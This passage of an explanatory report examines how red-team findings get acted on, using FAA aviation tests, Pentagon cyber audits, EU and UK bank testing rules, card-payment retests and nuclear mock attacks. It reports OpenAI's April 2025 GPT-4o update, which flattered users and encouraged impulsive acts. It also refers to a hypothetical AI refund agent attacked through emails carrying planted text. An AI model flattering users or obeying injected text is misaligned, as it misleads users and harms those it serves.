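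A developer can involve outsiders in the later steps. The retailer could publish a single address for reports, reply within a week, and say when it expects to finish the repair. After the repair, it could pay the person who found the flaw to attack the agent again. That person already knows one way in, did not help design the repair, and has no launch date to meet.

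## Findings that were reported but not acted on

Suppose the retailer's red team reports the refund flaw accurately, and a year later a second team finds it again. Nobody hid or disputed the first report, but it never reached the payments engineers, who the product manager assumed were dealing with the flaw.

Failures like this motivate the claim that a tester's independence is worth little unless someone has a duty to respond. The argument is that a test makes a system safer only if somebody acts on the result. People who are free to ignore a finding often do, the argument goes, because a repair takes time and money now, while the harm may never happen or may fall on others. On this view, independence alone does little to change this, since it protects what testers write but doesn't press readers to act.

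The second premise needs the most evidence. The Gujarat trial provides some, because accurate audits there led to cleaner plants mainly where owners expected serious consequences for doing nothing. The third premise has exceptions, which lead to the main objection that publication alone can force a repair. A company that fears losing customers may fix a published flaw within days even if no rule requires it, whereas a formal duty can become mere paperwork.

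A duty to respond is weaker than a duty to repair because the retailer could meet it without fixing the flaw, as long as a named person decides what to do about the flaw by a set date and tells the testers.

### The aviation red team before September 2001

After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promised to improve airline security, and in 1990 the agency set up a red team. Its four to eight members travelled to airports in the United States and abroad and tried to get past security undetected. The US Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, described the team's work in a letter to the president.

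Airlines were then responsible for screening passengers and bags, under FAA supervision. The FAA's local offices ran their own tests under rules meant to be fair to the airlines, so they put fake explosives in uncluttered bags where an X-ray operator could easily see them. The red team hid the fake explosives among other items, as a terrorist might, and reported high failure rates throughout its existence.

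At Frankfurt in 1996, the team planned 60 tests of how well screeners checked hold luggage. The screeners missed the fake explosive in all of the first 13. The FAA paused the tests to give the US airlines a chance to improve, but when it resumed them a few months later, the screeners missed another 18. The agency then ended the project. Based on 31 misses in a row, the true detection rate was at most 9% (at 95% confidence).

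Bogdan Dzakovic, who joined the team in 1995, alleged that FAA managers deliberately suppressed such results to protect the airlines. The Department of Transportation's inspector general investigated and agreed with him about the damage, but did not agree that the managers' motive was to protect the airlines.

| Dzakovic's allegation | What the inspector general concluded |
|---|---|
| Managers suppressed bad results | Managers grossly mismanaged the programme, but there was no proof of deliberate suppression |
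| Managers told testers not to return to airports that did badly | Follow-up tests were not part of the team's job |
| The team's manager ordered testers to give advance notice of visits | True for tests of one type of explosives scanner |
| An official had unfavourable data left out of a study of screening software | Witnesses disagreed, so the inspector general could not confirm it |
| The team's manager had an airline employee's damaging remark left out of a report | The manager denied it, and a colleague could not recall the remark |

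The manager said that advance notice saved wasted trips to scanners that were out of order. Failure rates rose slightly after the order, so the warnings do not seem to have made the results look better. But Dzakovic said that most testers had ignored the order and that they had begun using objects that were harder to spot. If so, the rise in failure rates is weak evidence about the effect of the warnings. He also called the investigation of his specific allegations superficial, but the Special Counsel considered the investigation's findings reasonable.

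The best-supported explanation for the lack of improvement is that follow-up was split among people who did not share information. FAA headquarters received the red team's reports but did not track whether anyone fixed the problems. It sent airlines letters demanding corrections and imposed some fines, but it did not routinely show the letters to the local offices that were supposed to follow up. The red team could have checked whether screening had improved, but it seldom went back to do so. There was no central record, and no one was effectively responsible for each finding.

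The FAA made some use of the findings. According to the inspector general, it had expected the poor results at Frankfurt and wanted to use them to persuade Congress to pay for better scanners. A regional manager also used X-ray images of the test bags to train the airlines' screeners, and met German officials, who agreed to add more layers of security. But nobody told the red team about this, and testers who report a total failure and never hear back can't tell whether it was quietly fixed or covered up.

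The Office of Special Counsel argued that aviation security suffered equally whether managers had suppressed the findings or neglected them. The harm to passengers is the same, but the remedy depends on the cause. If managers suppressed findings, the remedy is to protect the testers and discipline the managers. If they neglected findings, the remedy is to keep a shared record and make someone responsible for each finding.

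After September 11, 2001, the inspector general's staff ran their own undercover tests and still found "an alarmingly high incidence of testing failures". These results don't prove that better follow-up would have stopped the hijackers. The new Transportation Security Administration took over covert testing and set up a system for tracking recommendations and a database for comparing each airport's results over time. It also excluded every former red team member from the new testing programme, though the inquiry had blamed managers above them. The Special Counsel objected that the agency had not identified those managers or explained how it had held them accountable.

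### Weaknesses found by military red teams

The Pentagon had clearer rules than the FAA. In 2012, its inspector general reported that military organisations were not effectively fixing weaknesses found by the department's cyber red teams, and were not tracking them as a standing instruction required. The organisations agreed with every recommendation. DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) describes what the auditors found when they checked again. (DoD OIG is the Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General.)

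The auditors examined some weaknesses from the earlier audit and others that red teams had since found during military exercises, tests of new weapons and assessments of individual agencies. The organisations had fixed some, partly fixed others and done nothing about the rest. The public summary gives no figures for these groups. The closest available figure is for US Southern Command, which is responsible for operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. It sent the auditors evidence of work on 19 of 41 weaknesses, but none for the other 22 (54%).

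Some organisations had not assessed how much a weakness could harm their missions. Others had not set aside resources for repairs, or had not passed the red team's report to the people who needed it. The Pentagon had no organisation responsible for making sure they acted on the findings, and no process for holding them to account if they did not.

The audit made 14 recommendations. When it was published in 2020, one was closed and 13 were "resolved", which DoD OIG uses to mean that management has agreed to act or proposed a suitable action, not that it has fixed the problem. The Pentagon has since carried out most of the recommendations, but DoD OIG's status page lists four as open. One is for Southern Command to rank its remaining weaknesses and deal with the most dangerous ones immediately. The other three concern the number of red teams, their training and their tools.

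Sometimes people agree on a fix but fail to make it. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a weapon system in which staff had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. The next test team used the same weaknesses to take control of the system. Officials said they had found a solution but had not put it in place because of a contractor's error. In another case, testers exploited ten weaknesses that earlier assessments had identified. These examples come from individual test reports, so they do not show how common such failures were.

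Some weapons officials also questioned whether the tests were realistic, because the testers had received more information about the system than an enemy would have. Test organisations replied that real enemies have more time and money than a test team. Both sides have a point, but if the people who build a system can settle the argument themselves, they can lower a finding's severity without changing the system, so someone outside the programme should decide.

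### When the duty exists only on paper

The Pentagon's experience also raises a difficulty for the claim itself, because a duty to respond can exist for years without producing repairs. DoW OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026) gives an example. (The inspector general's office has used the name DoW OIG since the administration adopted "Department of War" as a secondary title in 2025.) The audit followed up on National Security Agency assessments, carried out at Air Force bases between 2019 and 2021, of the control systems that run services such as electricity and water. These assessments were not red-team exercises, but the problem of getting repairs done was the same.

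A Pentagon manual already required the Air Force to fix the weaknesses that assessors found, track them and check that the repairs worked. Auditors visited five bases and found progress at all of them, but also serious weaknesses that nobody had acted on. Officials in the civil engineering organisation had labelled some of these "other" because they affected systems the organisation did not own. The officials assumed the assessors had examined those systems by mistake. They contacted most of the owners only after the auditors raised the issue, several years after the assessments.

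At one base, the auditors found that a security manager had reported repairs nobody had made. All five bases lacked staff with the expertise to fix some of the weaknesses, so a stricter order alone would not have solved the problem.

A duty to respond to findings is likely to help only if it falls on a specific person who can act on them and someone else checks the result. At a retailer, for example, a rule that "the company will address all findings" would be nearly useless. It would be much harder to evade a rule that requires the head of payments to answer each finding within ten working days and the red team to confirm any repair.

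### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

At the FAA and the Pentagon, findings got lost or stalled after testers reported them. At OpenAI, decision-makers heard a warning before a launch but decided other evidence outweighed it.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

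This was expert review, not red teaming. Experienced model designers spent time with each new model to judge whether it responded helpfully and in line with the company's principles, rather than trying to make it fail. OpenAI informally called this process "vibe checks". It listed red teaming separately, which it did for its most advanced models and for risky new products.

The testers' unease was also too vague to count as a finding. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, a decision it later said "was the wrong call".

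Software developer Simon Willison wrote on his personal blog that he thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the user trial outweigh the experts' judgment (Willison, 2025). The user trial deserved less weight than it got because the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI judged its user trials partly by the same kind of rating. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, a model trained on these ratings may become more sycophantic and then do well in the trial.

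OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days and asked the testers to find examples of what bothered them. That might have turned a vague impression into a finding, with evidence to weigh against the user trial. The company's decision would be easier to defend if the only alternative had been to block every update that made an expert uneasy, since few updates would then be released.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

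OpenAI also promised to change its release process. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates too. These changes come closer to corrective action than restoring the old model, which was a correction. But the company set no dates for them, and it would still decide for itself whether a tester's concern was serious enough to stop a launch.

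Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to present the episode as an honest mistake. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes a partial explanation from Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users.

### When publicity leads to a repair

Of these cases, the ChatGPT episode best supports the view that publicity can replace a duty to respond. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the update, reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. OpenAI, which was also watching its own data, withdrew the update within days, apparently without needing a regulator or contract to compel it.

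Publicity worked well in OpenAI's case because anyone who used ChatGPT could notice the fault, complain about it and show other people an example. OpenAI also had an older version ready to restore. Publicity still came too late for users who had already acted on the model's bad advice. Honest customers would probably never see the refund flaw, so if the red team published the details before the repair, it would mainly inform thieves.

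Much of what the FAA and military red teams found was too sensitive to publish in full. Leaving out the details protects the system, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to press for repairs, because few people will complain to Congress without knowing what the weaknesses are or how many exist. The armed services also don't risk losing customers if they leave weaknesses unrepaired. The Pentagon's inspector general has published warnings about neglected red-team findings since 2012, but the 2020 audit still found many of the same problems.

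Publicity seems to have achieved more in Dzakovic's case. His disclosure led to an official inquiry and a public account of what had gone wrong, and the new agency consulted the inspector general when it set up its own testing team. But this depended on a formal legal process in which the Special Counsel could require the department to investigate and report back. Publication seems most useful when it backs up a duty to respond, for example when a tester may publish if the developer has not answered within a fixed period.

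### Measuring follow-up

A board or regulator can't read every finding, so it needs a few numbers that would reveal neglect. The number of closed findings is a poor choice, a point also made in the guidance for medical device makers. DoD OIG reported in one annual summary that the Pentagon had closed 200 of 530 cybersecurity recommendations, leaving 330 open in September 2019. The next summary listed 197 of 656 as closed, leaving 459 open. The number of closures barely changed, but the backlog grew by 39%, and its oldest items still dated from 2011.

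A high closure rate can hide recurring weaknesses. In a review of 12 audits published since 2019, DoW OIG (2026) counted 41 recommendations on finding weaknesses and installing software updates. The Pentagon had completed 35 of them, or 85%, and the inspector general had verified the work. Yet the auditors kept finding the same kinds of weakness in different parts of the department. Each organisation may have fixed its own problem without the others learning from it.

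**The age of open findings** shows whether anyone is dealing with the difficult ones. DoD OIG reported that the total number of open recommendations from all its audits stayed fairly steady in the year to March 2020, but the number of "aged" recommendations rose by 113%. The average time to repair is less revealing because it leaves out anything still unrepaired. If the retailer fixes nine flaws in five days each and leaves the tenth open for a year, its average repair time is five days.

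The average age of open findings is easy to manipulate. If ten severe findings have been open for 200 days and testers add 40 trivial ones that are five days old, the average falls from 200 days to 44. A manager can also close an old finding and reopen it under a new number, which resets its age to zero. The retailer's board should therefore ask for the age of the oldest severe findings, counted from the day somebody first reported each flaw.

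Deadlines can create a similar problem. DoW OIG warned that attackers can now target a known weakness within hours and that officials must reconsider how long repairs take. But ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) reports that many experts doubt shorter deadlines alone would speed up repairs, and think they could sometimes slow them down. Staff on one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install software updates within 21 days, although testing an update fully could take months. A team judged by the share of deadlines it meets may install an update without testing it properly, or pass off a stopgap as a repair. It would be safer to set a short deadline for containing the flaw and deciding what to do, and a separate one for the repair.

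**The share of closed findings that recur** shows whether repairs last. Suppose a large developer randomly picks 40 of its several hundred closed findings, and the red team can reproduce eight. The best estimate is that 20% of all the closed findings have come back or were never fixed, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 36%.

The simplest way to keep the number of recurring failures low is not to retest. The FAA could have reported almost no recurring failures because its red team rarely retested. A developer can also choose which findings to retest, or record a returning flaw as a new one because the attack used different wording. Choosing the findings at random prevents selective retesting. The red team should decide whether two failures have the same cause, so that the developer can't record old flaws as new.

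The number of accepted risks shows how often managers choose to leave a known weakness unfixed. A high number may mean that they are careless or that they are honest about what they can't fix. A very low number is also suspect, because managers can reduce it by leaving a flaw on a list of planned work for years, putting twenty flaws into one document, or calling a flaw someone else's responsibility. They can also persuade a tester to lower a flaw's rating until it no longer needs a manager's signature.

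The retailer could count flaws rather than documents, give each risk acceptance an expiry date, and record every change to a severity rating along with who requested it. The record of changes would reveal whether a developer often gets the red team's ratings lowered. It would not reveal a private conversation that influenced the tester's first rating, so agreeing on criteria before the test would still matter.

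Many of these tricks work because the people responsible for the repairs also keep the list of findings. The red team should keep its own list, with exactly one of three labels on every finding: repaired and retested, scheduled with an owner and a date, or accepted by a named person. If the red team has reported 60 findings and the product team can account for only 55, the board should ask what happened to the other five.

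## Testing and repair in banking, card payments and nuclear power

The retailer's board can choose whether to ask its product team about missing findings. In some industries, an outside body requires organisations to test their defences with simulated attacks and repair the weaknesses found. Such rules cover large financial firms in the European Union, companies that handle payment cards, and nuclear plants in the United States. The three sets of rules differ in how independent the attackers must be and in who checks the repairs.

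### Threat-led tests of European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. Article 24 requires all but the smallest firms to use independent testers, who may be their own staff. These firms must also rank and repair every problem found in testing, including routine testing, and have a method for confirming that no weakness remains.

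Article 26 requires a much harder test of firms whose failure could damage the financial system. A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. In a *threat-led penetration test*, the testers imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to attack that firm, and they may try to deceive its employees as well as attack its software. They test the live systems that customers use. Each firm must take this test at least once every three years, unless its supervisor changes the interval.

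The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules. They cover the banks that matter most to the financial system, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, clearing houses, and the largest exchanges and insurers. An authority can exempt a firm if a test seems unjustified. For the biggest eurozone banks, the authority is the European Central Bank (ECB). It uses TIBER-EU, a framework for red-team exercises that it first published in 2018. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), TIBER-EU is guidance on how to carry out a test that meets the binding requirements of DORA and the Commission's rules.

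Suppose a large bank has an AI agent that refunds disputed payments. The test begins when the ECB writes to one trusted person at the bank, who then joins a small *control team* that manages the test from inside. Only the control team, the bank's top management, the ECB, the testers and the firm that supplies the intelligence may know about the test, and they refer to it by a code name where they can. The security staff who defend the bank's systems must not know. If they did, they would be unusually alert, and the bank would learn little about how they perform on an ordinary day. If they find out early, the ECB may decide that the test does not count.

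Within six months of the letter, the bank must submit a document listing all its critical or important functions and justifying any it leaves out of the test. The bank's top management and the authority must both approve it. The retailer's customers could not know that nobody had tested the payments. A bank could still argue that its refund agent does not support a critical function, but it would have to persuade the authority, which can reject the document.

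An outside firm then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and what an attacker could learn about it. The bank's own staff are never allowed to do this work, even when they are allowed to carry out the attack. The firm proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three, with advice from the testers and the authority. This gives the test some of what IEEE calls technical independence, because the attackers do not have to start from the bank's assumptions about its enemies. At most one scenario may be based on an imagined future threat instead of current intelligence. That scenario could suit the refund agent, because criminals may not yet have a record of attacking this new kind of product.

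The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report weekly to the control team and the authority's test managers. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a *leg-up*, such as access to an internal network, so that they do not spend the whole period at the first barrier. Their final report must list every leg-up, so readers can tell which weaknesses the testers reached without help. This may prevent arguments like those US weapons officials had with their test organisations about how realistic the attacks were.

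### When a bank's own staff may carry out the attack

The biggest banks must use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but they must use external testers for every third test. A team that mixes staff and external testers counts as internal. If tests take place every three years, a firm that used its own staff whenever it could would face a fully external team once every nine years.

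An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm or its group for the previous 12 months. The authority must verify that the team has sufficient resources and that the firm has avoided conflicts of interest. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is stricter than the law. It allows internal testers only in exceptional circumstances, and they may not belong to the team that responds to incidents.

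The ECB prefers external testers because they bring a fresh perspective and may have more current skills. Internal testers already know which attacks the bank can detect, and the ECB sees a higher risk that an internal test will lack transparency. It recommends adding at least an experienced outside manager to an internal team. The argument for external testers is sound when the test imitates a foreign criminal group, but weaker when it imitates an attacker with an accomplice inside the bank, who would know much of what internal testers know.

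Outside testers still depend on the bank, which finds, hires and pays them. The bank cannot sign the contract if the authority considers the testers unqualified. The testers must supply at least five references and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. Their team needs a manager with five years' experience and two other members with at least two years each. A bank can depart from these criteria in exceptional circumstances if it deals with the added risk. Most of these conditions concern competence, which does not reduce a firm's wish to please its client.

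The authority's involvement probably does more to keep testers candid. Under TIBER-EU, the test manager can speak to the testers directly and can declare the test invalid if there are strong signs of foul play, so a bank that pressured its testers would risk having to repeat an expensive exercise. The ECB also insists that the test is not pass-or-fail, and the Commission encourages authorities to keep test managers out of the bank's ordinary supervision during the test. A bank that expects to learn from the test has less reason to want a mild report, though its supervisors will eventually see the results.

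The final report reaches the authority less independently. The testers deliver it to the control team within four weeks of the end of the attack, and the control team passes it on to the authority. Under IEEE's definition of managerial independence, the testers would send it to both at the same time. A bank would struggle to hide a serious finding that the testers had already mentioned in a weekly update, but it might persuade them to soften the wording or lower a rating before the authority saw the report.

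### A repair plan without a compulsory retest

After the attack ends, the defenders learn that it took place and write their own report on which of the attackers' actions they noticed and why the successful attacks worked. The red team's report must also explain the causes, so the authority can compare two accounts of the same failure from people with different interests. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides meet to go through it step by step and discuss what the testers might have done with more time.

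After the authority has checked both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan must describe the weakness and its root cause, the proposed repair, its priority and expected completion date, and the risks of not making the repair. It must also name who is responsible for the repair, whereas at the FAA nobody was effectively responsible for a finding once the red team had reported it.

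The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) illustrates the difference between a correction and corrective action, although it does not use those terms. If testers find computers that lack a security update, the bank must install it and, as far as necessary, strengthen its process for updating its other computers. One senior manager should be responsible for the whole plan. The bank may decide not to repair a weakness immediately if it considers the risk tolerable or if the repair would cost far more than it is worth, but it must justify this risk acceptance under its supervisor's oversight.

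Under this timetable, a weakness that testers find on the first day of a 12-week attack may not appear in a repair plan until 30 weeks later, not counting the time the authority needs to check the reports. For critical weaknesses, TIBER-EU lets the control team start repairs during the test, as long as doing so does not reveal the test.

The authority must approve the bank's summary, but the Commission's rules only require the bank to submit the repair plan. Under TIBER-EU, the authority also approves the plan before issuing an *attestation*, the certificate that ends the test. At the biggest banks, the bank's supervisors assess the plan and follow it up. The attestation confirms only that the bank ran the test according to the rules, not that the bank is secure or that anyone has carried out the repairs.

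Neither DORA nor the Commission's rules require the red team to attack the system again after the bank repairs it. The bank uses its own methods to confirm that the weakness is gone, and the next threat-led test may be three years away and use different scenarios. Supervisors can ask for better evidence, so the lack of a required retest matters less than it would at a company without a supervisor. But a plan marked "completed" would look much the same whether the bank had repaired the weakness properly or only applied a stopgap.

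It is too early to know how well the scheme works. The Commission's detailed rules took effect only in July 2025, and a full test under them can take more than a year.

### What British tests keep finding

Britain has run a similar programme, CBEST, for longer. It turned ten in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024), part of a series in which the UK's financial regulators publish lessons from recent tests.

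The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments. Testers exploited weaknesses such as computers without security updates, weak or carelessly stored passwords, accounts with more access than they needed, and help desks that did little to check who was calling. Some firms' monitoring was poorly tuned, which made it less able to catch an attack in its early stages. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment.

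Most of these are failures of basic precautions, and they are not new. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) states that its findings "again" highlighted the importance of such precautions.

The reports can't show that firms fail to repair what testers find, because they combine the results of many firms without naming them. Weak passwords at one bank in 2023 and at a different bank in 2025 would look like a single recurring fault. Attackers also tend to use the easiest way in, so simple weaknesses will dominate the findings as long as any remain. The share of a firm's old findings that the next team can reproduce would be far more informative, but the 2025 report does not include it.

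The regulators think shallow repairs are part of the problem, and warn that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place. They blame recurring vulnerabilities on faults such as poor equipment records and too little oversight of suppliers. They advise firms to assess whether a repair works in practice and has reduced the firm's exposure, not only whether it has been installed, and to have risk managers and internal auditors oversee the work. The report creates no new obligations.

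The same report gives a small example of how self-assessment can mislead. Firms scored their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and the average scores exceeded the targets in all four areas. These scores do not contradict the testers' findings, because a firm can know about threats without being able to stop them. But a director who saw only the scores would have been much less worried than one who read the list of weaknesses.

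British regulators also strongly encourage firms to hire a different testing company each time, and expect an explanation from those that don't. They say this varies the techniques used and reduces dependence on a single provider. Rotation may also make testers more candid, although it was not enough to keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

### Card payments and the compulsory retest

If the retailer takes payment cards, it already has to follow one of these schemes, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The standard comes from a council founded by the major card companies and is not a law. Companies agree to it in their contracts with the banks that process their card payments, and those that break it can face penalties or lose the ability to take cards.

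Version 4.0.1 of the standard requires penetration tests from inside and outside a company's network at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. An "internal" test is one that starts inside the network, whoever carries it out. The rule for internal tests, reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*, allows the tester to be a qualified employee or a qualified outsider but requires them to be organisationally independent. WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* gives the same conditions for tests from outside the network.

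The tester does not have to be an assessor or scanning company accredited by the card industry. *PCI DSS penetration testing*, a page by Strike, a company that sells security tests, calls this the most often misread part of the standard, even though it appears seven times in the section on penetration testing.

The two rules do not define organisational independence. GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing*, a guide by another security company, takes it to mean that the tester has no influence over how the tested systems are configured. On that reading, the engineer who wrote the refund agent's email filter could not test it, but a colleague whose bonus depended on the agent's launch could. GuidePoint Security adds that an assessor will ask about the tester's certifications, experience, methods and tools, all of which concern competence.

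The card rules require a retest after repairs, which the EU's DORA does not. Under WithPCI's *11.4.4 Exploitable vulnerabilities and security weaknesses found during penetration testing are corrected*, a company must correct the weaknesses that testers could exploit and then repeat the penetration test to verify the corrections.

The requirement lets the company rank the risk of each weakness itself, and the ranking determines how quickly it must act. The company must correct the weakness, but it doesn't have to analyze the cause or include new attacks in the retest. The retailer could therefore block the twelve successful emails, send them again and claim to have met the requirement.

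An AI agent that can refund customers' cards would probably count as a significant change, so the retailer could not wait for its next yearly test. But each company defines its own testing methodology, and one written years ago for networks and web pages might never include a test email with planted text.

### Freedom from cost and schedule at nuclear plants

US nuclear power has separate rules for the quality of safety equipment and for defence against armed attack. The quality rules, which date from 1970, are in Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They cover the design, construction and operation of equipment that prevents serious accidents or limits their effects.

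Criterion I of Appendix B, on organisation, requires the people who check quality to have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that others have carried them out. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

These checkers may work for the plant's owner. Criterion I allows different organisational structures as long as the checkers have direct access to the managers they need, so it is a useful model for an in-house red team. A tester at the retailer who reported to the product manager would not meet the criterion, because the product manager is responsible for the launch date. A tester who reported to the chief risk officer probably would. SR 11-7 recommends much the same for model validators at banks, but it is guidance, whereas Criterion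 I is a binding rule.

Under Criterion XVI, the operator must promptly identify and correct any "condition adverse to quality", such as a malfunction, a defective part or a deviation from requirements. If the condition is significant, the operator must also determine the cause, take action to prevent a repetition, and report the cause and the action to the appropriate managers in writing. In the terms used for the refund agent, every fault needs a correction, and significant faults also need corrective action.

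The threshold is practical, because fully investigating every worn valve would leave nobody free to investigate the dangerous faults. ISO 13485, the medical device standard, similarly requires action in proportion to a fault's effects. But the operator initially decides which faults are significant, so a manager who wants to avoid a long investigation can classify a fault as minor.

Something similar happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only the thin inner lining in one place. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid for years but treated them mainly as something to clean up and did not trace them to their source. Criterion XVI was binding throughout but did not prevent the damage, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) resident inspectors did not catch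 the problem in time either. The NRC later fined the operator $5.45 million.

### Mock attacks and the guard company

The NRC tests plant security separately from Appendix B, which was not written with attackers in mind. In these *force-on-force exercises*, a mock attack team with simulated weapons tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor, and the plant's guards try to stop it. Plants know about the exercises in advance, partly for safety, because real armed guards have to remain on duty at the same time. The exercises therefore measure how guards perform when they expect an attack, whereas the EU's tests of banks are secret so that defenders don't expect one.

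Before September 2001, each US nuclear plant had a mock attack exercise only about once in eight years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then redesigned the programme and wanted a better-trained attack force. In 2004, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, hired the security company Wackenhut to provide it. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so its employees would often stage mock attacks on sites that their colleagues defended.

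Critics, including the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, objected that Wackenhut had little reason to make its own guards look bad. The Government Accountability Office told Congress in September 2004 that the arrangement raised questions about the attackers' independence. Earlier that year, the Department of Energy's inspector general had reported on a 2003 exercise at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, where Wackenhut supplied the guards. Two members of the guard force had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before the exercise, and the inspector general considered the results unreliable.

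The NRC had a reasonable defence. Its own staff oversaw the exercises and judged the results, and attackers could not take part at the plant where they normally worked. Critics feared that the new force would attack half-heartedly, but the problem at Y-12, which was outside the NRC's authority, was a leak to the guards. The critics could not cite a half-hearted attack by the new force because the redesigned programme was only just starting.

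But keeping attackers away from their own plants addresses only their personal conflict of interest, not the company's. A Wackenhut employee could still attack another plant that Wackenhut guarded, where the company would benefit if the guards won, or one guarded by a competitor, where it might benefit if they lost. In the accountants' terms, the attackers may well have been independent in fact, but a reasonable outsider would have doubted it. That doubt also harmed the guards, because it made a good result at a Wackenhut plant harder to believe.

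Congress addressed the problem in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The NRC must now hold these exercises at each plant at least once every three years and mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. It must also ensure that operators correct material defects in their defences, and it must report to Congress every year on the results and the repairs. The law lets the NRC decide which measures against conflicts are necessary, and the industry continued to supply the attackers.

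Under NRC security rules issued in 2009, mock attackers in exercises that the NRC observes must be independent of the people who manage or carry out the plant's security, including contractors. Operators must also use their corrective-action programme to track security failures, correct them and prevent them from recurring. The rules extended the approach of Criterion XVI beyond faulty equipment to what mock attackers find.

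That change may have mattered as much as the rules on conflicts, because even a fully independent attack force would not have solved two problems that the Government Accountability Office raised in the same 2004 testimony. It said the NRC was not verifying that plants had corrected all their security violations, and was not sharing lessons from one plant with others.

### What a company could adopt without a regulator

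| | EU threat-led tests | Card payments | US mock attacks on nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Outside firms at the biggest banks; elsewhere, staff may do two tests in three | Qualified staff or outsiders who are organisationally independent | An attack force supplied by the industry, in exercises the NRC oversees |
| Who pays | The tested firm | The tested company | Plant operators |
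| Who sees the result | The firm's managers and defenders, and the authority | The company and any assessor who checks its compliance | The operator, the NRC and Congress; the public gets few details |
| Who checks the repair | The firm, with follow-up by its supervisor | Whoever repeats the penetration test | The operator, with follow-up by the NRC |

In all three industries, the tested companies pay for the testing, directly or through their trade association. None uses a pooled fund run by an independent administrator, as reformers have proposed for AI. The EU and the NRC instead rely on an official who watches the test, and the card industry relies on a rule about the tester's place in the organisation. Random assignment and repeat checks, which were tried in Gujarat, are not standard in any of the three industries.

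A company could adopt many of the best features on its own. The retailer could keep its next test secret from the staff who monitor the refund agent, and have an outside firm choose the threats. It could write down its reasons for leaving any function out, give the testers a minimum amount of time, and ask testers and engineers for separate accounts of the cause. It could also adopt the compulsory retest from the card rules and, from Criterion I, a reporting line free from cost and schedule pressure. This combination would be better in some respects than any of the three schemes, because the EU rules lack a compulsory retest, the card rules do not require an account of the cause, and nuclear guards know when the attack is coming.

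It is harder for a company to bind itself to such rules, because the board that adopts them can also suspend them shortly before an important launch, when they matter most. A European bank cannot skip a threat-led test because it has had a bad year, and a nuclear operator cannot withhold the results of an exercise from the NRC. A regulator can also block an unsuitable tester and punish a company that ignores the test's findings. A private company's directors may promise to do these things, but outsiders have no other assurance that they will.

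Another difficulty is that the company supplying the model behind the retailer's agent may refuse to give the retailer's testers access to its systems. Under DORA, contracts for technology that supports a bank's critical functions must oblige the supplier to take part in threat-led tests. A single customer would struggle to negotiate such a clause, but a supplier that wants to sell to banks across the EU has little choice about accepting it.

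Regulators also see test results from many firms. A bank could not have learned from its own tests alone that help desks and stored passwords were weak points across the British financial sector, and few banks would have shared their findings with competitors. An industry association could collect the same information if its members trusted it with their test results.

Private companies can enforce testing, as they do in the card industry. Losing the ability to take cards would ruin most shops, so they accept the industry's rules even though those rules are not law. The bank in the retailer's case has similar power on a smaller scale. It could refuse to connect the refund agent to its payment system until an independent team had attacked the agent, a named manager had committed to a date for each repair, and the team had attacked it again. But the bank would be protecting itself, and might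 care much less about a flaw that exposed the details of people who bank elsewhere.

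## What AI laws and voluntary agreements require

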